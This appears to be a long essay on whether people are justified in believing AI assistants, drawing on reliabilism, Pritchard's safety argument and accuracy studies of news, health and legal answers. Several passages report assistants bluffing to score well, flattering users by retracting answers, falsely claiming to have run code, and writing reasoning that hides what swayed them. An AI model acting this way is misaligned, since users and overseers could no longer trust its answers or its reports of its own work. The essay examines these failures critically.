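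The theories come closest to agreeing about the medicines. A local reductionist will want evidence that the assistant is reliable about drug interactions, and its success with dates is not evidence of that. Lackey's view also requires some reason to accept this kind of report. A non-reductionist might grant Ruth a default right to believe the answer, but she did not mention her doses or her state of health when she asked. An adult who takes prescribed medicine ought to realise that these can change the answer, so she has a normative defeater. She would be better justified in believing the assistant if she had given it those details and had some reason to think it accurate about drug interactions.

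## Is being right most of the time enough?

Suppose Ruth's assistant gives the right year for 98 treaties out of every 100. Most people would say that she may believe its answer about the next one, and one of the best-known theories of justification supports this view. But according to a recent argument, merely trusting a source like this can't give her knowledge, even if its answers are nearly always true.

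### Process reliabilism

Process reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable. Goldman said that perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection have reliability in common: "the beliefs they produce are generally true" (quoted in Hila 2024, *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*). The believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable or how it works. For example, a person who has never heard of the retina can have justified beliefs about the cup in front of her.

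"Generally true" sets no exact threshold. Nobody expects a process to be perfect, and few would accept one that was right 55% of the time. In Ruth's case, the process also includes how she uses the assistant. Her beliefs will be true less often than the assistant's answers if she words her questions badly or misreads the replies, and more often if she notices and rejects the absurd ones.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, applied the theory to computer simulations, which scientists rely on although no human could follow all the steps. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process "epistemically opaque" to a person if she does not know every element of it that matters to whether the result is justified. For most large computations this is unavoidable, because human lives are too short and human memory too small. If justification required going through the steps, nobody would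 be justified in believing a simulation's results. Durán and Formanek conclude that it requires only a reliable process, and they call their version of the theory computational reliabilism. They describe four sources of reliability:

- tests that the program calculates correctly and that its results fit the real system
- tests of whether the results hold up when modellers vary their assumptions
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
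- the expert knowledge that goes into the simulation.

Durán has since extended the framework from simulations to algorithms more broadly. An AI assistant does better on some of these sources than on others. Its developers can test it on questions whose answers they know and reword a question to see whether the answer changes, and it has a history of use. But a climate scientist chooses the equations in her simulation and knows roughly where they stop applying, whereas no historian wrote the part of a language model that produces the year of a treaty. The case for believing the model's answer therefore depends more on the tests and the history of use.

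Humphreys favoured a reliabilist approach to computers but thought that counting successes was not enough. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, illustrates the objection with a facial recognition program that nearly always identifies the right suspect. If it then picks out an innocent person, its success rate hardly changes, yet Humphreys held that an error this serious can be a reason to stop calling the program reliable. A real example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked properly. About 37 seconds after launch, a value for horizontal velocity was too large for the space the software allotted to it. The rocket veered off course, began to break up and destroyed itself.

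Durán answers that such errors happen when one of the indicators of reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing. The Ariane case fits this well, since the engineers had not adequately checked the old software against the new rocket's flight path, and its good record came from conditions that no longer held. This seems a better diagnosis than Humphreys's. Most experienced doctors have made at least one serious mistake, and patients don't conclude that all of them are unreliable. But a serious mistake can show that a source was never reliable on a certain kind of question. If Ruth's assistant gave her neighbour dangerous advice about two medicines, Ruth would have good reason to ask how well anyone had tested it on medicines, but little reason to doubt its answers about treaties.

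### Pritchard's argument from safety

In Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, the objection to counting successes is more radical. Pritchard grants that generative AI, the kind of AI behind today's assistants, is accurate with a high degree of probability. He argues that this is not enough:

1. Trusting a source involves relying on it, and relying on something is appropriate only if the outcome is safe, meaning that it could not easily fail to happen.
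2. A high success rate does not guarantee safety.
3. Generative AI is indifferent to truth. Its answers are usually true, but they could easily have been false.
4. So relying on it is not appropriate, and it is not trustworthy.
5. Knowledge requires safety too. So a person whose only basis for a belief is that an AI said so does not have knowledge.

Pritchard supports the second step with the example of a parachute that opens 99% of the time. Because of a design flaw, it comes close to failing every time someone pulls the cord. He says nobody should trust it, despite its good record. He also gives the example of an old car that starts every morning, but only barely.

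His other main case is a national lottery. A player thinks about the enormous odds against her and concludes that her ticket has lost. She is almost certain to be right, but she does not know that it has lost, because it would have won if a few balls had fallen differently. She would know if she read the result in a respected newspaper, because newspapers take great care over lottery results and she could not easily have formed a false belief that way.

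The evidence for the third step is how assistants go wrong. They sometimes invent facts, and even the sources cited for them, and they usually back down as soon as a user objects. Pritchard thinks that neither an honestly confused person nor a liar would give in so readily. He calls the underlying fault "epistemic indifference", a phrase he borrows from Johan Fredrikzon. The system produces true statements by default because it was trained to imitate what knowledgeable people write, but it has no concern for whether they are true. He also points out that image-reading systems can describe one picture correctly and fail completely on another that, to a human, looks identical.

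Pritchard allows that a user can still know something with an assistant's help if she has independent support for it. If she is alert to hallucinations and ready to check what she reads, her belief can have a safe basis, even though the assistant alone would not have given her one.

### Does safety differ from a high success rate?

The parachute example is less convincing than it looks. A second model could also fail once in a hundred jumps but open perfectly the other 99 times. A skydiver who knew both failure rates for certain would have no reason to prefer either model. The first seems worse mainly because its near-failures make it hard to believe that its 99% success rate will last. Pritchard says skydivers carry a reserve parachute to make their landing safe, not because the main one has a low success rate. But the reserve also improves the success rate. If each parachute fails once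 in a hundred jumps and the failures are independent, both will fail only once in ten thousand jumps.

The lottery example separates knowing something from usually being right about it. Suppose one ticket in ten million wins and the newspaper misprints one result in a hundred thousand. A player who concludes from the odds alone that his ticket lost will be wrong less often than one who checks the newspaper. Most people still think that only the newspaper reader knows her ticket lost, so the difference between the two players can't be that she is right more often.

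If an assistant gives the correct year of a treaty because thousands of documents stated it and training fixed it firmly in the model, several things would have to be different for it to give a different one. A correct answer is closer to a lucky guess if the assistant has seen the treaty mentioned once and picks a likely year.

### Knowledge and justification

Pritchard's fifth step concerns knowledge, but the main question for Ruth is whether she is justified. The lottery player doesn't know that her ticket has lost, yet it would be very odd to call her unreasonable for believing it has. A process reliabilist has to say her belief is justified, because the way she formed it almost never leads to error. Some philosophers think she should be extremely confident that the ticket has lost without quite believing it. Either way, she would be foolish to spend money as if she had won. So Ruth could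 be justified in believing the assistant about the treaty even if Pritchard is right that she doesn't know the year.

His first step goes further, because it makes relying on an unsafe source inappropriate even for people who aren't seeking knowledge. This seems too strict. One of his own examples of trusting an object is a golfer who trusts a weather app's forecast for tomorrow. The golfer knows the forecast could easily be wrong, but he is still sensible to rely on it because the worst likely outcome is a wet round of golf. A parachutist needs a much safer source because the worst outcome is death. How safe a source has to be appears to depend on how much harm a mistake would do, and a wrong answer about her medicines would harm Ruth far more than a wrong date in her son's homework.

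### Why language models hallucinate

Whether assistants could easily be wrong depends partly on where their errors come from. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the errors to both stages of a model's training. It proves that the first stage, learning to predict text, leads to false statements even if every sentence in the text is true.

Their proof compares producing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a pile of plausible statements, half of them true and half false, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. The rate at which the model produces errors, *G*, and the rate at which it sorts statements wrongly, *S*, are related by

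*G* ≥ 2*S* − *V*/*E* − *δ*.

Here *V*/*E* is the number of valid responses divided by the number of wrong ones. It is small for a question like a person's birthday, which has 364 wrong answers. The term *δ* measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and ordinary training tends to keep it small. So a model that often misclassifies true and false statements will often produce false ones.

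Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a stranger's birthday the way it can work out the spelling of a word it has rarely seen. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, the number of facts that appear only once in a text helps to estimate how many are missing from it. Large models seldom make mistakes about facts that people mention constantly, such as Einstein's birthday.

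Other errors come from how models process text. In ten separate trials, the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered two or three. Models process text in chunks, which makes it hard for them to count the letters inside a chunk. A related model that worked through the word letter by letter got the answer right.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A program that answered from a fixed list of facts and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The second stage of training could in principle teach an assistant to do something similar, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to because of how developers grade their models. Nine of the ten influential tests they examined mark each answer right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. On such a test, a model that guesses a birthday has one chance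 in 365 of earning a point. Guessing therefore always gives a better expected score than admitting ignorance, as it does on a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

The researchers saw this behaviour when they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in advance. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine, and "I don't know" earns zero. A model that is right with probability *p* then scores *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points on average by answering. This is above zero only if *p* is greater than 0.9, so below that level the model scores better by answering "I don't know".

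This account gives Pritchard some support. A test that gives no points for either a false answer or "I don't know" treats them as equal, and developers who tune a model to do well on such tests will get one that bluffs. The three birthdays are also clearly unsafe answers, because even if one had been correct, the model would probably have given a different date on the next attempt.

But a student who bluffs on the questions he can't answer may still know the rest of the subject thoroughly. The same grading also rewards true answers, so training favors truth on questions where the model has some basis for an answer. Kalai and colleagues also cite research which found that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answer is likely to be right. This would be surprising if truth made no difference to the model. It is fairer to say that training has given many assistants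 too little incentive to hold back answers that were likely to be wrong.

An assistant's readiness to retract its answers doesn't show much about how accurate it is. It suggests that the assistant is responding to the user's displeasure, and an assistant trained to please might retract a correct answer just as quickly. If so, users can't learn much from the retraction about how the assistant reached its original answer.

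### A rough measure of safety

Safety is hard to measure because it concerns what could easily have happened, not only what did. One can get some idea of it by asking the same question several times and then asking very similar ones. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did both in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They asked each of 18 models every question six times.

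The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on all four tries, or 16 right answers out of 16. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%. The weakest model fell from 69% on a single try to 19%.

Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model that made mistakes at random on 2% of its tries would give 16 right answers in a row only about 72% of the time. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries and scored 92.4% on the stricter measure. That is better than random errors would predict, because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. It answered most of the others correctly on every try. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and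 half from questions that it answered inconsistently.

These results suggest that safety is a property of an assistant's answers to particular questions, not of the assistant as a whole. Pritchard describes generative AI as a generally unsafe source. But by his own definition, safety depends on whether a belief could easily have been false when formed in the same way, and asking about a famous date may be a different "way" from asking about an obscure one. How finely to divide questions is also a problem for track records. A model can apparently be safe on one question and unsafe on a similar one. In one group of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The models gave 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined. Seeing a model answer those three correctly would not have warned a user about the fourth.

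The "way" of forming a belief may also include settings the user never looks at. When the researchers reduced how much GPT-6.2 Astra reasoned before answering, its score on the strict measure fell from 92.4% to 74.3%.

The exam is a seriously limited guide to how safe Ruth's three beliefs are. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a small panel of models had got wrong, so everyday questions are probably easier. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and Ruth sent no images. On groups of text-only questions, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure. The models could not search the web, and most of the exam tests counting, reasoning and reading rather than memory for facts. The results show that a model can score high on single tries even when some of its answers are fragile, but not that an assistant's answer about a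 well-known treaty is fragile.

### Do human experts pass the same test?

People also make mistakes on easy questions. Four people answered one question from each group in the exam, without calculators or other aids, and were right 90.8% of the time. That figure is slightly inflated because the researchers had removed every group whose question fewer than three of the four people answered correctly. On one question the researchers tried out, about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty. Nobody asked them to give 16 answers in a row, but if their errors had been random, they would have gotten all 16 right only about one time in five. Human errors may be concentrated on certain questions too, however.

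These were ordinary people, whereas Pritchard compares AI with experts answering questions in their own field. He accepts that experts get confused and sometimes deceive, but he thinks they differ from AI because a confused expert is at least trying to say something true.

Trying to tell the truth doesn't make an answer safe. A sincere witness with poor eyesight may easily misidentify a stranger, while a pocket calculator's sums are about as safe as anything could be, even though it isn't trying to tell the truth. Pritchard could reply that an informant who cares about truth will notice when she doesn't know enough to answer and say so, whereas an indifferent one will fail where nobody expects it. This is a good reason to prefer a careful pharmacist to an assistant that bluffs. But it depends on how often each goes wrong without warning, which only evidence about particular pharmacists and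 assistants can settle.

His newspaper example is a more useful comparison. The printed lottery result is safe because the newspaper has a routine for getting it right, whether or not the typist cared about truth. An assistant that looked up the treaty in two good reference works and compared the dates would have a similar routine. If it did this dependably, Ruth's belief might be safe even though she had checked nothing.

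### Does the user need to understand the source?

So far the argument has been about facts that Ruth may be unable to detect, but an internalist will also ask what reasons she has for her belief. Schneider argues in *Chatbot Epistemology* that chatbots fail by both standards. They are not reliable enough for an externalist, because they hallucinate and their workings are obscure. For an internalist, the user, or experts she can trust, must be able to tell how the chatbot generated its output, where its "reasons" came from, whether anyone had tampered with it, and what went wrong when it made a mistake.

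Even the developers can't fully see how a model reaches its answers. Schneider describes a 2025 study in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its smaller models solved a simple arithmetic problem and found that the steps were not the ones the model had claimed to take. Outside experts often can't examine commercial models at all, and the companies' own researchers may feel pressure not to publicise defects.

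Schneider was writing mainly about models available in August 2024, so the externalist half of the case needs newer evidence. That half also conflates opacity with unreliability. As computational reliabilists insist, opaque workings don't make a source unreliable.

The best reply to the internalist half is that internalists don't demand as much elsewhere. Neither a patient nor a neurologist can say how a doctor's brain arrived at a diagnosis, but the patient has evidence that the doctor is competent. Ruth could have similar evidence about an assistant from her own experience or from published tests. Outsiders can test a closed system just by asking it questions, as Kelly and colleagues at Google did with models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

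Schneider's other worry, which she calls the challenge of diachronic justification, is harder to answer. When a company updates a model, the system changes even if its name stays the same, and evidence about the old version does not automatically apply to the new one. In Kelly and colleagues' results, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50% on their strict measure and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74%. A user who relied on one version's results would have misjudged the other. New tests can supply the missing evidence, provided that somebody runs them and the user hears about the results.

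Hila accepts that language models increasingly pass on information reliably, and that this gives users justification of the reliabilist kind. But users don't get reflective justification, which requires grasping why something is true. An engineer can use Pythagoras's theorem because a trusted source states it, or because she has followed a proof. Both give her a reliable result, but following the proof also lets her see why it must be correct, defend it, and notice where it doesn't apply. Hila thinks that models only transmit information whose basis people have already established. If everybody takes the results and nobody works through the reasons, fewer people will in time be able to check or improve them.

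This is a reasonable worry about a society, or about a student who gets an assistant to do her geometry, but it has less force against Ruth. She would also have lacked reflective justification if she had learned the treaty's date from a book, and Hila doesn't demand it of her there. Hila asks people to assess the reliability of their sources when they can't assess the reasons for a claim themselves, and applies the stricter duties in their own areas of competence. By this standard, Ruth needs to understand how to run her shop, and can rely on a source she has reason to think reliable for the treaty's date.

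The claim that models only pass on what people have already established also looks out of date. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. There was no earlier human proof of such a result for a model to pass on. Formal verification lets mathematicians accept the result without relying on the AI's word, but Ruth has no similar check for her medicines.

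### Trustworthy at what?

Pritchard treats trustworthiness as something that generative AI has or lacks. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, treat it as specific to a task and a matter of degree. They define being trustworthy at a task as having a strong disposition to meet one's obligations to do it. Machines have no good will or moral character, but they have functions, and functions create standards. A knife, for example, ought to cut because that is its function.

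A thing's function can come from what its designer intended or from a history of success, in which people keep making that kind of thing because it has proved useful. When the two kinds of function conflict, the one with the history of success takes priority. Suppose an AI system for diagnosing cancer is designed so that it cannot recognise the most ordinary tumours. Simion and Kelp argue that even when it works as designed, it is less trustworthy than its rivals, because people keep using such systems for their ability to find tumours.

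Critics argued that if the function of YouTube's recommendation system is to keep people watching, it could perform that function perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories, and it would be strange to call such a system trustworthy. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reply that it would be trustworthy only at keeping people watching. Somebody can be a trustworthy member of a criminal gang in the same sense.

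The reply works, but it makes the account less helpful to users than it first appears. Even if a user knows that a system is trustworthy, she has to find out what it is for before she can safely believe what it tells her. Baggio's standard for assistants had the same problem, since part of an assistant's function may be to please. The advantage of Simion and Kelp's account is that it allows an assistant to be trustworthy at some tasks and not at others, which fits the evidence about where models make mistakes.

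Kelp and Simion also point out that trustworthiness does not always make trust permissible. A joker might surround a trustworthy person with misleading evidence that he is a fraud, and then nobody ought to trust that person. Good evidence can also support trusting a source that is in fact poor. Even if a company built an excellent assistant for questions about medicines, Ruth would still need some reason to think she was using that one.

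## How much does the accuracy of AI assistants vary by subject?

Published tests could give Ruth some of the evidence she lacks about her assistant. One of the broadest is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by Artificial Analysis, in which models answer specialist questions without searching the web. Other researchers have studied requests more like those ordinary people make, about the news, their health, the law and the assistant's own work. The error rates they found range from a few percent to over 60%, partly because subjects differ and partly because the researchers counted different things as errors.

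### A test of specialist knowledge

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of the test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. Each question has one short, exact answer, such as the heating value of coal coke in millions of Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The models were instructed that it was better to admit ignorance than to answer wrongly.

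Another model then graded each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of answers in those four groups, the three main measures are:

- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

The index runs from −100 to 100. A model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones, or if it declines every question. A wrong answer lowers the score by as much as a right one raises it, so answering improves a model's score on average whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right, which is a low threshold for a question about medicines.

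In November 2025 only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero, and the best, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of the test, with 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy and those it had already published, corrected some others and added new ones. Models scored about two points lower on average on the new version, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The leaders listed in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* still scored far higher than the 2025 models: Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.

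The leading model also varied by subject in the first results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science. A smaller model, Grok 4 Fast, ranked seventh in science but sixteenth overall. Someone who chose an assistant by its overall rank could therefore have missed a better one for their subject.

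Artificial Analysis still publishes results by domain, in a chart that marks the best score in each domain green and the worst red. Because the colours are set separately for each domain, they show how models compare with each other in law, but not whether a particular model is better at law than at health. Ruth has one assistant and three questions, so she needs a comparison between domains more than one between models.

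Another test, HLE-Diamond, does compare different kinds of question within one model. Half of its 1,000 very hard academic questions mainly require reasoning, and half mainly require knowledge. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 got 78% of the reasoning questions right but only 58% of the knowledge questions. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 78% and 50%. A user who has watched an assistant work through a difficult problem might easily overestimate its accuracy on obscure facts.

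### A hallucination rate is not an error rate

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave GPT-6.2 Astra a hallucination rate of 59%. The rate is how often the model gave a wrong answer, instead of admitting that it did not know, on the questions it failed to get right. Because the rate leaves out every correct answer, it does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are false.

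For example, Claude Fable 5.1, whose other two scores are public, answered 68% of the questions correctly and had an index of 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly (68 − 46). The remaining 10% were partly correct or not attempted. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, was therefore about 69% (22/32). But it gave a clearly right or clearly wrong answer to about 90% of the questions, so a user who received one of those answers had about a 24% chance (22/90) of being misled.

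The same arithmetic works for other models. The first two rows of the table below use results from Jackson and colleagues on the 2025 questions, and the last two use Artificial Analysis' results on version 1.1. Fable's hallucination rate, Carbon's accuracy and all the figures in the last two columns are calculated from the published scores. The final column leaves out partly correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of answers offered |
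|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% | 22% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 11% | 5% | 7% |

Haiku had one of the lowest hallucination rates in 2025, yet more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. Although it guessed only occasionally, it got so few questions right that its guesses still outnumbered its correct answers. Fable had a much higher hallucination rate, but its answers were far more likely to be correct.

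Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer questions correctly than Fable but was much better at declining those it couldn't answer correctly. Carbon is therefore the better source on these questions for someone who will believe every answer, even though it will more often give no answer. Gemini 4 Argon had an even lower hallucination rate, at 4%. Since Argon's index was below the top three, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

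### Everyday questions are easier

None of these percentages is a good estimate of how often an assistant misleads people in daily life. The test's designers wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tried them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. Suppose people ask an assistant 1,000 questions, and it gets 900 easy ones right and 24 of the other 100 wrong. A tester who discards the easy questions will report an error rate of 24%, even though the rate for users is 2.4%.

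GPT-5 answered about half of the AA-Omniscience questions wrongly, but it did much better on prompts representative of real ChatGPT use, with web search switched on. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that 4.8% of the reasoning version's responses to these prompts contained at least one major factual error, compared with 11.6% of the faster version's. Web search accounts for part of the difference between the two tests, and OpenAI was evaluating its own product.

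The two kinds of test again gave very different results for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web (2026) reported a fall from 12.2% to 4.2% in OpenAI's own testing. Both tests showed a large improvement, but a reader who saw only the 51% figure would trust Astra much less than one who saw only the 4.2% figure.

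Hard tests can also make assistants look better than they are in practice. The AA-Omniscience questions are precise and unambiguous, whereas users may leave out details, as Ruth did with her doses. The questions are in English and lean towards British and American sources, so the results are weak evidence of whether an assistant will get a tax deadline right for a small town elsewhere. The leading scores also come from models on high effort settings, which a user of a free assistant may not get. A long answer to an ordinary question also contains many claims, any of which may be wrong.

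### News

The largest study of assistants and news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages. They assessed more than 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

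The 45% figure covers sourcing problems as well as false statements, although it is often quoted as the share of answers that were false. Sourcing was the most common fault, with 31% of answers having serious problems such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. Major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. ChatGPT, for example, still named Francis as pope after his death. Inaccuracies are the main concern for a user who only wants to know what happened, but sourcing also matters to anyone who wants to repeat the story and say where it came from. Gemini did much worse than the other assistants, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

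In an earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, 19% of the AI assistants' answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors. Of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or did not appear in the article. Gemini also said that Britain's health service advised against vaping as a way to stop smoking, when the service recommends it.

Neither study graded human journalists in the same way. The nearest comparison is Scott Maier's *Accuracy Matters* (2005), which asked people named in American newspaper stories to check them. They found errors in 61% of local news and feature stories. Some of these were trivial or matters of emphasis, so the figure isn't directly comparable to the assistants' 20%, but it shows that strict readers can find fault with a large share of professional work too. The important difference may be in the kind of error, since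 newspapers seldom misidentify the pope, and a reporter who misspells a name has usually still spoken to the person.

All the assistants in these studies date from 2025, and the models behind them have improved greatly since. But news will probably remain harder than history, because a model can't have learned this morning's events in training and early reports are often wrong.

### Health questions from ordinary users

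People can reach the wrong answer to a health question even when they use an assistant that is able to answer it correctly. *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with 1,298 people in Britain. Participants read short medical scenarios written by doctors, then judged what condition might be responsible and what to do about it, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

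When the models received the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

In the conversations, users often left out symptoms that a doctor would have asked about. The models often mentioned a relevant condition among other suggestions, but users didn't reliably pick it out. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. When two people described much the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

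The participants were acting out a written case, and someone with a real headache may describe it better or consider the reply more carefully. The three models are also old, but a newer model would remove only some of these failures. It might ask better follow-up questions, but it still couldn't use a symptom that nobody mentions. The result is directly relevant to Ruth's question about her medicines, because she left out the doses and her medical history. A test score for drug interactions would measure how well the assistant does when it has both.

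Models have done better in comparisons with doctors. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 health conversations, with physician-written criteria for what a good reply should include. Physicians who wrote replies without help scored lower than the best models. When OpenAI asked physicians to improve replies from its April 2025 models, they did not raise the scores. The criteria reward thoroughness, which favours models because they easily write long answers, and a reply can miss a criterion without saying anything false. OpenAI still uses the test, which appears in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

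Together, the two studies suggest that a good assistant may answer a well-informed question as well as a doctor would in writing. In a consultation, though, much of the doctor's skill is in finding out what the patient forgot to mention.

### Legal research

Many lawyers have filed documents citing cases that an AI assistant made up. Companies responded with tools that search a legal database before they answer, and some advertised these as free of hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested that claim in *Hallucination-Free?*, using just over 200 legal questions. The tools, from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. GPT-4, without a legal database, hallucinated on 43%.

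The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support its claims. The second kind is hard to notice because the case exists and the link works, so only someone who reads the judgment will discover that it doesn't support the answer. The researchers also included false assumptions in some questions to test whether the tools would correct them. For example, they asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented in the case that legalised same-sex marriage across the United States. She had been in the majority, but one tool gave a reason for her supposed dissent.

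The test used tools from 2024 and deliberately included difficult questions. AI products scored higher in a later comparison by the evaluation company Vals AI, which in October 2025 put about 200 American legal research questions to three specialised products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The specialised products cited better authorities than ChatGPT did.

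An assistant that outscores lawyers on research questions may be less reliable for laypeople, though it still looks like a good source for someone who could otherwise only guess. The test questions were well framed, as a lawyer's would be, but a tenant who asks whether her landlord can evict her may not realise that the answer depends on a clause in her lease. An average score of about 75% also means many poor answers, which a lawyer is better placed than a tenant to recognise.

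### Reports on the assistant's own work

Assistants also make claims about their own actions, such as having run a program, read a document or checked a figure. Evidence suggests that these claims are less reliable than one might expect, given that the record of what the assistant did is usually in the text it is working from.

In April 2025 the research group Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. The model often claimed to have run computer code, although it had no means of doing so. When a user pressed it about one result, it said that it had done the calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT.

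OpenAI then measured the problem for the *GPT-5 System Card* by asking models about charts that it had removed from the questions. o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. In a sample of real conversations, OpenAI judged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's to be deceptive in some way, such as claiming work that the model hadn't done. As with factual questions, the rate is much higher in a test designed to provoke the fault than in ordinary use. OpenAI apparently still considers the problem worth monitoring, because the system card for GPT-6 Astra includes separate tests for deception about coding and for what the model does when its search tool is broken.

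An assistant's account of how it reached an answer may be even less reliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

People also misreport the reasons for their choices. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but they explained their choice by its quality, and nobody mentioned its position. But people are generally quite good at reporting whether they did something. If Ruth's accountant says he phoned the tax office this morning, he is either telling the truth or lying, and most accountants don't lie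 about that. When an AI assistant says it has confirmed the deadline, that statement on its own is weaker evidence that it checked.

### What web search changes

Web search makes the largest difference on short factual questions whose answers are online. OpenAI's SimpleQA test has more than 4,000 of these questions, chosen because earlier models did poorly on them. GPT-4o answered 38% correctly from memory, and OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a version with web search answered 90% correctly. If search helps about as much with questions about obscure treaties, an assistant that searches is a much better source for Ruth's son's homework than one that doesn't.

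But all four assistants in the European broadcasters' study could search the web, and the legal tools could search their databases. Search replaces some errors of memory with errors in finding, reading and attributing sources. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center tested attribution alone in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025). They gave eight AI search tools extracts from 200 news articles and asked each to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary search engine could find every article from its extract. The AI tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly and seldom expressed any doubt. Their error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

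A model also needs some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in software usually means Model Context Protocol. A model without this knowledge might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and retrieve irrelevant pages. A model also has to recognise when it needs to search. As Jackson and colleagues point out, a model that misjudges its own knowledge will sometimes search unnecessarily and sometimes fail to search when it should. The second mistake is easy to make with the tax deadline, because the model will have last year's date in memory and nothing about it looks out of date.

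## When does a track record justify trust?

Published tests seldom cover exactly what a user wants to know, so she may prefer to rely on her own experience. Suppose Ruth has looked up ten of her assistant's answers about treaties, found them all correct, and concludes that the eleventh is probably correct too. Hume thought that all trust in testimony rested on this kind of reasoning, and local reductionists accept it as a good ground for trusting a particular source. The strength of Ruth's evidence depends on how many answers she has checked, how she picked them, and how closely they resemble the eleventh.

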